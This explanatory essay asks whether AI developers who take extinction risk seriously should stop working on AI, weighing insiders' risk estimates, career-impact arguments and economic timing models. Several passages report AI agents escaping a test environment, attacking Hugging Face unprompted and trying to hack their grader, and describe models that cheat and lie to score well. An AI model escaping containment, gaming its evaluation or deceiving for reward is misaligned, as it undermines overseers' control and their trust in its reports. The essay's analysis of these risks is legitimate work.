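# Should AI developers who take existential risk seriously stop working on AI?

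## What does it mean to stop working on AI, and who is asked to do it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's ability to shape its future. Many people who build such systems take this risk seriously. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time, and all three have continued to train new ones. Critics ask why the executives do not stop if they believe what they signed.

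By late 2026 several people inside these companies had estimated the risk. In September Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He was backing up a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned over the danger, but Hubinger stayed. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than humans would obey its creators, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, a range that NDTV repeated in a syndicated article the same month. In November Paul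 Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit two months earlier, put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

These numbers measure different things. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Amodei's has no date and includes outcomes short of extinction. Christiano has given at least four figures, which are easy to confuse. The 10 per cent is for a takeover. He also gave "maybe 20 percent" for a wider set of events, in which people are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage within a year (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). His third figure, one in three, is the chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul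 Christiano*). It concerns what AI could do, not what it will do. The fourth, a coin flip, is the chance of a takeover if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). All of these are informed guesses, but the puzzle arises for anyone who sincerely holds any one of them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it unacceptable to run a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone by the end of the decade, in an interview recorded on 11 September 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). He agrees with the critics that nobody should run a risk of that size, but he insisted in the same interview that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Two months later Christiano, a member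 of OpenAI's board, gave roughly the same number for an AI takeover in a single year. A takeover need not kill everyone, and Christiano was speaking only for himself, so the two men come close to contradicting each other but do not flatly do so.

Amodei has meanwhile moved away from giving a single figure. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reported that he told CNN on 12 September that a flat 10 per cent sounds like a roll of the dice. He said the risk is very low if industry and governments take the right path, and could be higher than 10 per cent if they take the wrong one. In November, Amodei (2026) argued again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the size of the risk, so "how" to build AI matters as well as "whether". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than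 he argues for it, and that he has to, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The reply seems fair when applied to the claim that the right choices make the risk very small, because Amodei's own employee says the company has no plan yet for the hardest case. But part of Amodei's point still holds, because someone deciding whether to take part needs to know how much doing so would change the risk, and an estimate of the total risk doesn't show this.

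### What the danger consists of

Loss of control is the danger behind Christiano's figures. Developers train a model to score well on tasks rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Christiano and Wiblin describe models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise the cheating. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that behaved the same way and was better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design might leave its developers unable to correct it or switch it off.

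The worry became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No one was hurt, but Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked those targets without being asked and also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over or see humans as obstacles.

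Disaster could also come from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Race pressure makes both dangers worse, because a company that fears its rivals has less time for precautions. It also has a strong reason to let AI systems design and train their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry, and that it could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results.

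### Who could stop, and what stopping would involve

An AI developer, in the broad sense, is any person or company whose work helps to build advanced AI. This breadth makes "stop working on AI" ambiguous, because stopping means something quite different for an employee, a company, a research field and a whole society.

The mildest step an employee can take is to change roles, for example from training larger models to protecting existing ones from theft. She can also leave the company and keep working on the risk elsewhere. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, suggests the UK AI Security Institute, university groups and non-profits such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Or she can leave AI altogether, as Coxon did.

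A company can hold back one model, suspend one kind of research or shut down entirely. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. According to Patel, Christiano wants a longer but still partial stop, in which companies pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system halfway through, and the companies would have to keep going even if they saw their own models going wrong. Amodei has stated a condition for stopping entirely: if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

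Because nobody decides on behalf of a research field, it stops only when enough researchers individually refuse to continue, or when they come to share a rule about what a decent researcher will not do. One possible rule, which 80,000 Hours reports that some people already hold, is never to do work that speeds up AI while there is no plan for making it safe.

A society can decide by law to stop working on AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development in the United States until a federal regulator exists. A coordinated pause is a halt or slowdown that binds all the leading developers at once, and many insiders who would not stop alone favour some version of it. In July more than 1,000 tech employees, including Amodei, called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced systems, according to The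 Straits Times. Someone can consistently sign such a letter and keep working on AI if they think a joint slowdown would help but stopping alone would not.

By stopping, critics usually mean abstention, which is doing no work that helps to build advanced AI, whether by refusing, quitting or closing down. When the chief executives talked of slowing down in September 2026, they were not offering to abstain. Altman wrote on 14 September that slowing does not mean stopping. Amodei's first essay uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. His second essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

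Christiano's own case shows why deciding whether one agent should stop does not settle whether another should. When he joined the OpenAI board, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Two months later he said of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". So he thinks the companies should stop a central part of their work, and that he should sit on the board of one of them. Wilkins found this absurd and asked why people with such beliefs were not ripping the wires out of the walls.

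The two judgements are consistent because the two acts would have different effects. Christiano sits on the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI. His work there does not obviously make the models more powerful, his resignation would not halt the research he objects to, and he joined because he thinks the company could cut the risk substantially if it rose to the occasion. But Wilkins has a point about power, because a board member can do more about a company's conduct than an engineer can. If OpenAI carries on as before, having joined to change it will become a weaker justification each year.

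Conversely, a company that does more good than harm may still employ people who ought to leave, perhaps because their particular job only makes the models stronger, or because they are easily swayed by the opinions of those around them, a danger that several people raised with 80,000 Hours.

### Measuring what the work does

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work is work whose main aim is to make them less likely to cause catastrophe. Because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim, a single project can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Christiano helped to invent. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This made models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful, which drew in customers and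 money. 80,000 Hours concedes that it arguably sped up the whole field.

Acceleration means bringing forward the date when dangerously powerful AI exists, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies contribute to it, including jobs in sales, fundraising and human resources, because whatever makes the company more successful helps pay for the next model. Among technical jobs, it expected building ever larger models to accelerate AI most and fine-tuning finished models to accelerate it less. The guide with that ranking was last substantially updated in August 2024, while Christiano's worry in 2026 was about algorithms.

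Acceleration is not always bad, either. If computing power keeps growing while research stalls, progress may later come in a sudden jump, leaving less time to adapt and to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but still thinks that avoiding work that mainly accelerates AI progress is a reasonable rule of thumb.

The net impact of a person's work is the difference between how things go if they do it and how things go if they take their best alternative. The employer's overall impact is a separate question. 80,000 Hours holds that a person in a well-chosen safety or security role can reduce the risk even at a company that is, on the whole, making the world more dangerous. Useful work can also have a negative net impact, if the same person would have been more useful elsewhere.

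Since nobody knows in advance how things will go, the usual tool is expected value: the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take an engineer considering a job at a frontier AI company, with invented numbers. Compared with her best alternative, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her work lowers the probability of human extinction by 2 in a million, and a 30 per cent chance that it raises that probability by 6 in a million. The expected change is

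0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (+6) = +0.4 in a million.

So the job will probably help, but on average it adds 0.4 in a million to the risk, which is roughly 3,200 expected deaths with about eight billion people alive. If the bad case were 4 in a million instead of 6, the job would on average reduce the risk by 0.2 in a million and would look worth taking. She has no way to tell a 4 from a 6. There is a further question, about confidence thresholds, of whether a favourable average would be enough or she should also be fairly confident of doing more good than harm.

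### The reasons for carrying on

People who take the risk seriously but keep building AI usually give one or more of three reasons, which the syndicated article on NDTV sets out. The first is that the benefits are worth the danger. Amodei, for example, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The second is that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without real systems to study. The third is that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one will build powerful AI anyway.

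These reasons do not apply equally to everyone. The benefits of advanced AI give a society reason to want it eventually, but the society has to weigh them against any extra safety a delay would provide. The need for real systems to study is a much stronger reason for a safety researcher to work on AI than for a salesman. The race gives a company or a country a reason to develop AI, but it does not settle whether any particular engineer has to do the work.

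## Why might people who fear AI be obliged to stop building it?

The case for refusing that work starts from something the engineer already believes, that AI could kill everyone, and adds four further claims:

1. There is a serious risk that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Most work at frontier AI companies accelerates the arrival of dangerously powerful AI.
3. Acceleration raises the risk.
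4. The good that people can do from inside these companies does not make up for the harm.
5. People with the same skills could do more good elsewhere.

Defenders of the argument conclude that people who do this work should stop.

The 80,000 Hours career guide argues that the overwhelming majority of jobs at AI companies speed AI up, so a large effect of taking one, "maybe the main effect", is to leave everyone less time to reduce the risk. The guide calls this argument simple and very powerful. But it does not conclude that everybody should leave, because it counts some roles at the companies among the best available for preventing a catastrophe. Stricter critics tell every engineer who asks not to work at these companies. They think no company is on track to solve the hard problems of controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that most safety work inside the companies either enables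 further progress or provides an excuse for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI.

The conclusion that developers who fear AI should stop building it depends on the principle, which hardly anyone disputes, that people ought not to make a catastrophe more likely without a good enough reason. AI's benefits might be a good enough reason, but the five claims don't mention them. So the argument also needs the premise that the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner do not justify the extra risk.

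### The danger

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will develop drives of their own and pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) would have both a motive and the means to kill everyone. A common reply is that AI executives talk up the danger to attract investors or to look responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status") that whether a warning is profitable doesn't affect whether it is true, so people should study the technology rather than the executives' motives. They also doubt that the executives have been exaggerating. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but they say he left that threat out when he addressed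 Congress in 2023 and listed privacy, children's safety and cybersecurity among his concerns.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against scaling up AI.

Someone can think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too pessimistic and still accept that the risk is serious. Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade, which is far from certain doom, and the argument is addressed to people with views like his. It is harder to say how large the risk must be to outweigh the benefits, and the answer depends on what AI offers and what waiting would achieve.

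### Does the work speed AI up, and is speed dangerous?

It is hard to deny that the typical job at an AI company speeds up AI development, since even a sale helps pay for the next model. The best reply is that this is true of most jobs but not all. 80,000 Hours thinks some roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk could even slow AI down, as an engineer who stops a rival from stealing a model plausibly does. Many applicants also reply that someone else would do the job if they didn't, but 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak.

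People disagree more about whether acceleration raises the risk. It might, because it leaves less time to prepare, but delay has other effects too.

A pause in AI development could backfire by letting unused computing power build up. If the supply of computing power doubles every year and developers stop training larger models for four years, they can use sixteen times as much when they start again. Without the pause, they would have built models with two, four and eight times as much, and researchers could have looked for warning signs in each. People in the field call the unused stock a hardware overhang or compute overhang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and notes that algorithms might also keep improving while training is paused. He adds an extreme version, in which the pause lasts until people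 can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them.

How much this worry matters depends on the kind of delay. AI companies are major buyers of the most advanced chips, so a long halt would give chipmakers less reason to build factories, and the stock of chips would probably grow more slowly than in the example. A government could also raise a limit on training in steps instead of lifting it overnight. Even an abrupt restart would come after four extra years of safety research, which might be worth more than the intermediate models. The overhang reply is strongest when dangerous AI is a long way off, because slowing down early could then make the last stage of development faster and more dangerous. If Christiano is right that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, slowing down now would mostly add time to that last stage, when it is most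 useful.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, major wars and the misuse of weaker AI, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background risks against the one-off risk of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do). In models of this kind, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch by proportionally more than the background risks lower its chance of surviving the year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

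Suppose, for illustration, that launching AI today would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and that all other existential risks together come to 0.1 per cent a year. The first year of waiting then lowers the AI risk by 2 percentage points, while the other risks lower the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a point. Waiting continues to reduce the total risk for about 29 years, until the AI risk is a little under 1 per cent. The other risks are therefore a good reason not to wait for perfect safety, but they are a reason to hurry now only if they are much larger than this or if safety work achieves very little.

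80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that an unusually responsible company could reduce the risk by moving faster than careless ones. As the guide notes, this argument could justify working on AI only for people who think such a company exists, and it depends on what the rivals would do.

### Working from inside, or elsewhere

An engineer could accept all of this and still believe she does enough good from inside the company to make up for it. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons she might be right. Insiders can have stronger models to study, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. They can also help set an example that other companies follow. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safeguards, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year.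 A responsible company could also test its systems for danger and warn others, use early AI systems to improve security, or press governments for useful rules.

People who advise against taking any safety research job at an AI company value the research but expect one more researcher to make little difference, because the companies put far more effort into making models powerful than into making them safe. A company may also use safety researchers' findings to improve its products, and their contracts may forbid them from taking the findings elsewhere.

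They are equally doubtful that she could warn the world from inside. As the stakes rise, companies will probably restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. She therefore has a reason to wait until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then it may be too late. There may never be a single moment that looks alarming to outsiders. Companies can also discourage speaking out. 80,000 Hours reports that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry. But Hubinger gave his estimate publicly and kept his job, so an insider can sometimes warn people about the general danger without leaving, though warning them about a particular secret system would be much harder.

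There is little disagreement that the hope of steering the company is a weak reason for a new engineer to join. She would have to reach a position of influence, keep her own judgement on the way up, and then push for decisions that go against the company's financial interests. 80,000 Hours, although much more favourable to these jobs, says that wanting to influence a company's decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It encourages employees to complain or resign over serious harm but expects that in many cases this will make no difference. The argument for influence from inside therefore works for someone with a specific safety or security job, or with real power, as Christiano has on OpenAI's board, but it does little to justify the work of an engineer who makes models stronger and hopes to improve the company's conduct on the side.

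Whether an AI company employee has better alternatives matters only if her job does some good, because she has reason to quit a harmful job even if she then does nothing. Strict critics say she could nearly always do more good elsewhere, because anyone good enough to do research at a frontier AI company can do good research outside one, and because AI policy badly needs technical people. 80,000 Hours agrees that there are far more outside options than there used to be, but it doesn't think outside work is always as effective, since the companies control the most advanced systems. That caveat applies to only a few specialists. A recruiter or salesperson at an AI company could work in almost any industry, and nearly all of those jobs would do less to speed up AI.

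### Are AI's benefits worth the risk?

Someone might accept all five claims and still keep working on AI because they think its benefits are worth the danger. The economist Charles Jones (2023) built two simple models of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the first, society decides for how many years, T, to use advanced AI. Every year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and looks for the T that gives the highest expected wellbeing. The answer is to continue for as long as

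δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. On the left is what another year of AI costs in expected lost life, and on the right is what it adds to consumption. The size of the population cancels out, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He assumes that AI would raise annual growth to 10 per cent, from the 2 per cent Americans are used to. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, using AI for another year costs 6 per cent of a year's consumption and gains 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but the calculation shows that a small difference in risk can reverse the decision.

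When society does go ahead, it should stop once v has risen to 10. How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit. Jones finds that society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and in Jones's model the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction is 4 per cent. With γ = 3, the risk worth taking is only 2 per cent.

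In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

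| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, because with γ at 1 or below any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. He notes that much of economics uses values above 1. In the other two rows, higher consumption alone justifies very little risk. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1 per cent chance of extinction, because people are already close to the maximum well-being that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth would bring them closer.

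Longer lives change the answer because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. A year of life gained offsets a year of life lost, however rich people are. In the model, the weight society gives to the future shrinks each year by 1 per cent plus the death rate. Halving the death rate reduces the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. Society could then accept a one-in-four chance of losing that future and break even, which accounts for most of the 26.9 per cent in the bottom right corner.

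Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people live longer. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because there is more to lose. If lifespans double, it rises to 91 per cent, partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones gets a limit of 50 per cent for doubling everyone's lifespan.

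So an AI developer's defence depends heavily on medicine. A 10 per cent risk, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about twice what Jones's second model allows at γ = 2 if AI brings only fast growth, but about a third of what it allows if lifespans also double. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases therefore supports his case far more than any forecast of economic growth does. Jones also notes that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. This is a problem for well-paid AI developers, who would be taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

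Jones treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, although many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out safety research that could lower the risk over time, and he acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has stopped falling. This second omission matters more to whether developers should stop working on AI, because his second model compares adopting AI with never having it, while an engineer who quits at most delays it.

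### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom considers when to develop superintelligence only from the viewpoint of people alive now. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

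(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Like Jones's second model, this says nothing about waiting.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in his model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. These effects almost balance, and according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* the best delay is about eight months. At an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is over nine years, and at 5 per cent it is zero.

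The earlier example had the same AI risk and the same rate of safety progress, but there it was worth waiting 29 years. The two examples differ only in what counts as a loss during the wait. For someone who wants humanity to survive, ordinary deaths do not threaten that goal, so the loss from a year's delay is the 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from some other cause. For someone who cares only about people now alive, every death during the wait counts as a loss, which shortens the worthwhile wait by almost three decades.

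Bostrom's constant death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. If 2.5 per cent of eight billion people died each year, about 550,000 would die each day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. With the real death toll, about 136,000 people whom a successful launch would have saved die during a day's delay, but the delay also lowers the risk by about 0.0055 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving about 440,000 lives. The death toll would rise as the present population aged, so this does not justify waiting indefinitely. But it suggests that even people who care only about those now alive should want to wait years rather than months.

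In the paper's model, discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, whereas assuming that life after superintelligence will be twice as good removes the delay altogether. Bostrom also says that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. Such a breakthrough would greatly weaken the case for hurrying, but he does not estimate how likely it is without superintelligence.

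Bostrom uses his most elaborate models to challenge the claim that acceleration raises the risk. He assumes that safety research will progress rapidly for about a year after AGI exists, because researchers will probably learn most about making it safe once they have the actual system to study. In one scenario, where AGI would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for about sixteen months before releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, an engineer who brings AGI forward may be benefiting people now alive.

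However, her hurrying helps them only if the pause follows. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A company with a three-month lead can't pause for sixteen months without being overtaken unless its rivals also agree to stop. If nobody pauses, hurrying has brought the danger closer and lost the period in which he expects safety work to be most productive. He accepts that the ideal timing may be unachievable and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

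The sharpest objections to Bostrom's argument concern whose interests he counts. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom made his name by stressing the vast number of people who could live in the future, but leaves them out of this analysis. Bostrom says so openly and defers the wider analysis to later work. Haggstrom calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to stand behind it. He also thinks the analysis ignores what people want, and guesses that most would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to be taking the gamble for other people's benefit. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate moral issue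 from the size of the benefits.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points in an online discussion. One said that people care about their children's lives and the world's survival as well as their own years in good health. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. That is a real problem for the simple calculation, under which any chance of success above 3 per cent would be enough. Bostrom answered that he does not claim his viewpoint is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

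Read that way, the paper is valuable because it quantifies a downside of delay that its advocates often overlook. But it is easy to misuse, and one reader predicted that people would cite it as vague support for acceleration. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced his summary of it in *Import AI 445* with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though his next line allowed that a pause near the very end might make sense.

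### If every premise holds

If all five claims are true and the benefits do not justify the extra risk, then a person with a typical job at a frontier AI company should leave it for other work. This applies to engineers who make models more powerful and to people who sell the models or raise the money. It does not apply to every role, because the acceleration claim covers only most roles, and the argument exempts anyone who reduces the risk by more than she adds to it. The argument also does not imply that humanity should never build superintelligence. As Bostrom reads them, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually, after a very long delay.

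The argument depends most on the premise that acceleration raises the risk. If it doesn't, speeding AI up does no harm that good work inside the companies would have to make up for, and people get the benefits sooner without any loss of safety. The strength of the premise depends on how much each year of delay improves safety. Bostrom's simplest timing model illustrates this with an extreme case. If safety research makes no progress, people now alive do best to launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk, since waiting only means that more of them die before the launch. At 99 per cent, they do best never to launch. If research steadily cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay at a 95 per cent risk is more than fifteen years.

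Delaying AI is useful only if people use the time to make it safer, whether one counts only people now alive or future generations too. For someone who counts only the living, losing faith in safety research can therefore weaken the case for delay, unless the risk is so high that nobody should launch at all. Someone who also counts future generations has much less reason to hurry, whether or not they trust safety research, because humanity can wait far longer than any one person can. An engineer who moves from capabilities work to effective safety work both stops shortening the delay and makes that time more useful.

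## Is asking developers to stop the same as demanding certainty that their work does good?

The argument for stopping doesn't require certainty. Someone can doubt each of its five claims to some degree, still accept them all, and conclude that a typical engineer should leave a frontier AI company. But it is easy to mistake the argument for a stricter demand that nobody should work on AI unless they are certain their work does good.

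The argument for stopping is that abstaining has better results on average than doing the work. Demanding certainty is stricter, because it allows a developer to do the work only if she is certain that its net impact is positive. A person can think abstaining is better on average while being quite unsure of it, just as someone can prefer one route to the airport without being certain that it is faster. A person can also demand certainty without having any opinion on whether AI work usually does harm.

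Some critics only weigh the work's benefits against its harms. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin discusses the dozens of people who work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He replies, "It is not net-positive." He thinks their estimate is wrong, but he doesn't say they needed to be certain of it.

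An engineer could also hold only the certainty standard. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that a job would lower the risk of extinction, and she thinks the harm it might do is no larger than the good. She expects the job to do good on average, but she turns it down because she isn't certain. Another engineer might hold both views. She thinks capabilities work probably makes extinction more likely, and even if she changed her mind, she would still refuse to do it until someone proved it safe.

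Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, neither asks developers to stop nor demands certainty that their work does good. He left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks Anthropic does good in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also wrote that he was "not sure" that joining was the right decision.

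Carlsmith also believes that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's whole future. He can consistently believe this and take the job, because an estimate of the total risk doesn't show whether his own work raises or lowers it.

### How confident is confident enough?

The confidence a developer needs depends on how much good and how much harm she might do. Suppose a job does an amount of good g with probability p, and otherwise does an amount of harm h, where g and h are both differences from her best alternative. The expected value of the job is

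p × g − (1 − p) × h.

This is positive when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × h. Adding p × h to both sides gives p × (g + h) > h, so the job does more good than harm on average when

p > h / (g + h).

For the engineer in the earlier example, with a possible good of 2 in a million and a possible harm of 6 in a million, the threshold was 6 / (2 + 6), or 75 per cent. She was only 70 per cent confident, so the job didn't meet it. If the possible harm were 4 in a million, the threshold would drop to 67 per cent and the job would meet it.

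Only the ratio of harm to good affects the threshold:

| Possible harm compared with possible good | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One third as large | 25% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 19 times as large | 95% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

The table would never reach 100 per cent, however far it was extended, because a high enough probability of doing good can outweigh any finite harm. Someone who insists on certainty has to treat harm as infinitely worse than an equal amount of good. She would have to refuse a job that was almost sure to lower the risk of extinction a lot because of a one-in-a-billion chance that it would raise the risk slightly.

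Asking for 95 per cent is far more moderate, and people might do so for different reasons. They might think the possible harm is 19 times as large as the possible good, which makes 95 per cent the break-even point. Or they might think the good and the harm are the same size, say one in a million either way, but that the harm should count 19 times as much. The formula alone would then put the threshold at 50 per cent, so they need a further reason, perhaps a moral one, for giving harm the extra weight.

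The formula also leaves out the possibility that the job makes no difference, which may well be the most likely result for one employee among thousands. Suppose a job has a 10 per cent chance of helping, a 1 per cent chance of doing equally large harm and an 89 per cent chance of changing nothing. This is a good bet, because the job is ten times as likely to help as to harm. But an engineer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of doing good would turn it down because it will probably have no effect. She should instead ask how likely the job is to help if it makes a difference. Here that chance is 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent.

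### An engineer with a one-in-four chance of a horrible mistake

Drake Thomas works on capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks this reduces existential risk on net. In an online discussion, he also gave a chance of around 25 per cent that doing so is a "horrible mistake" and immensely harmful for the world.

If his work does good in all of the remaining 75 per cent, good is three times as likely as harm, so the job has a positive expected value only if the harm would be less than three times as large as the good. If the good counts as 1 and the harm would be twice as large, the job's expected value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25. If the harm would be five times as large, it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, and he should quit.

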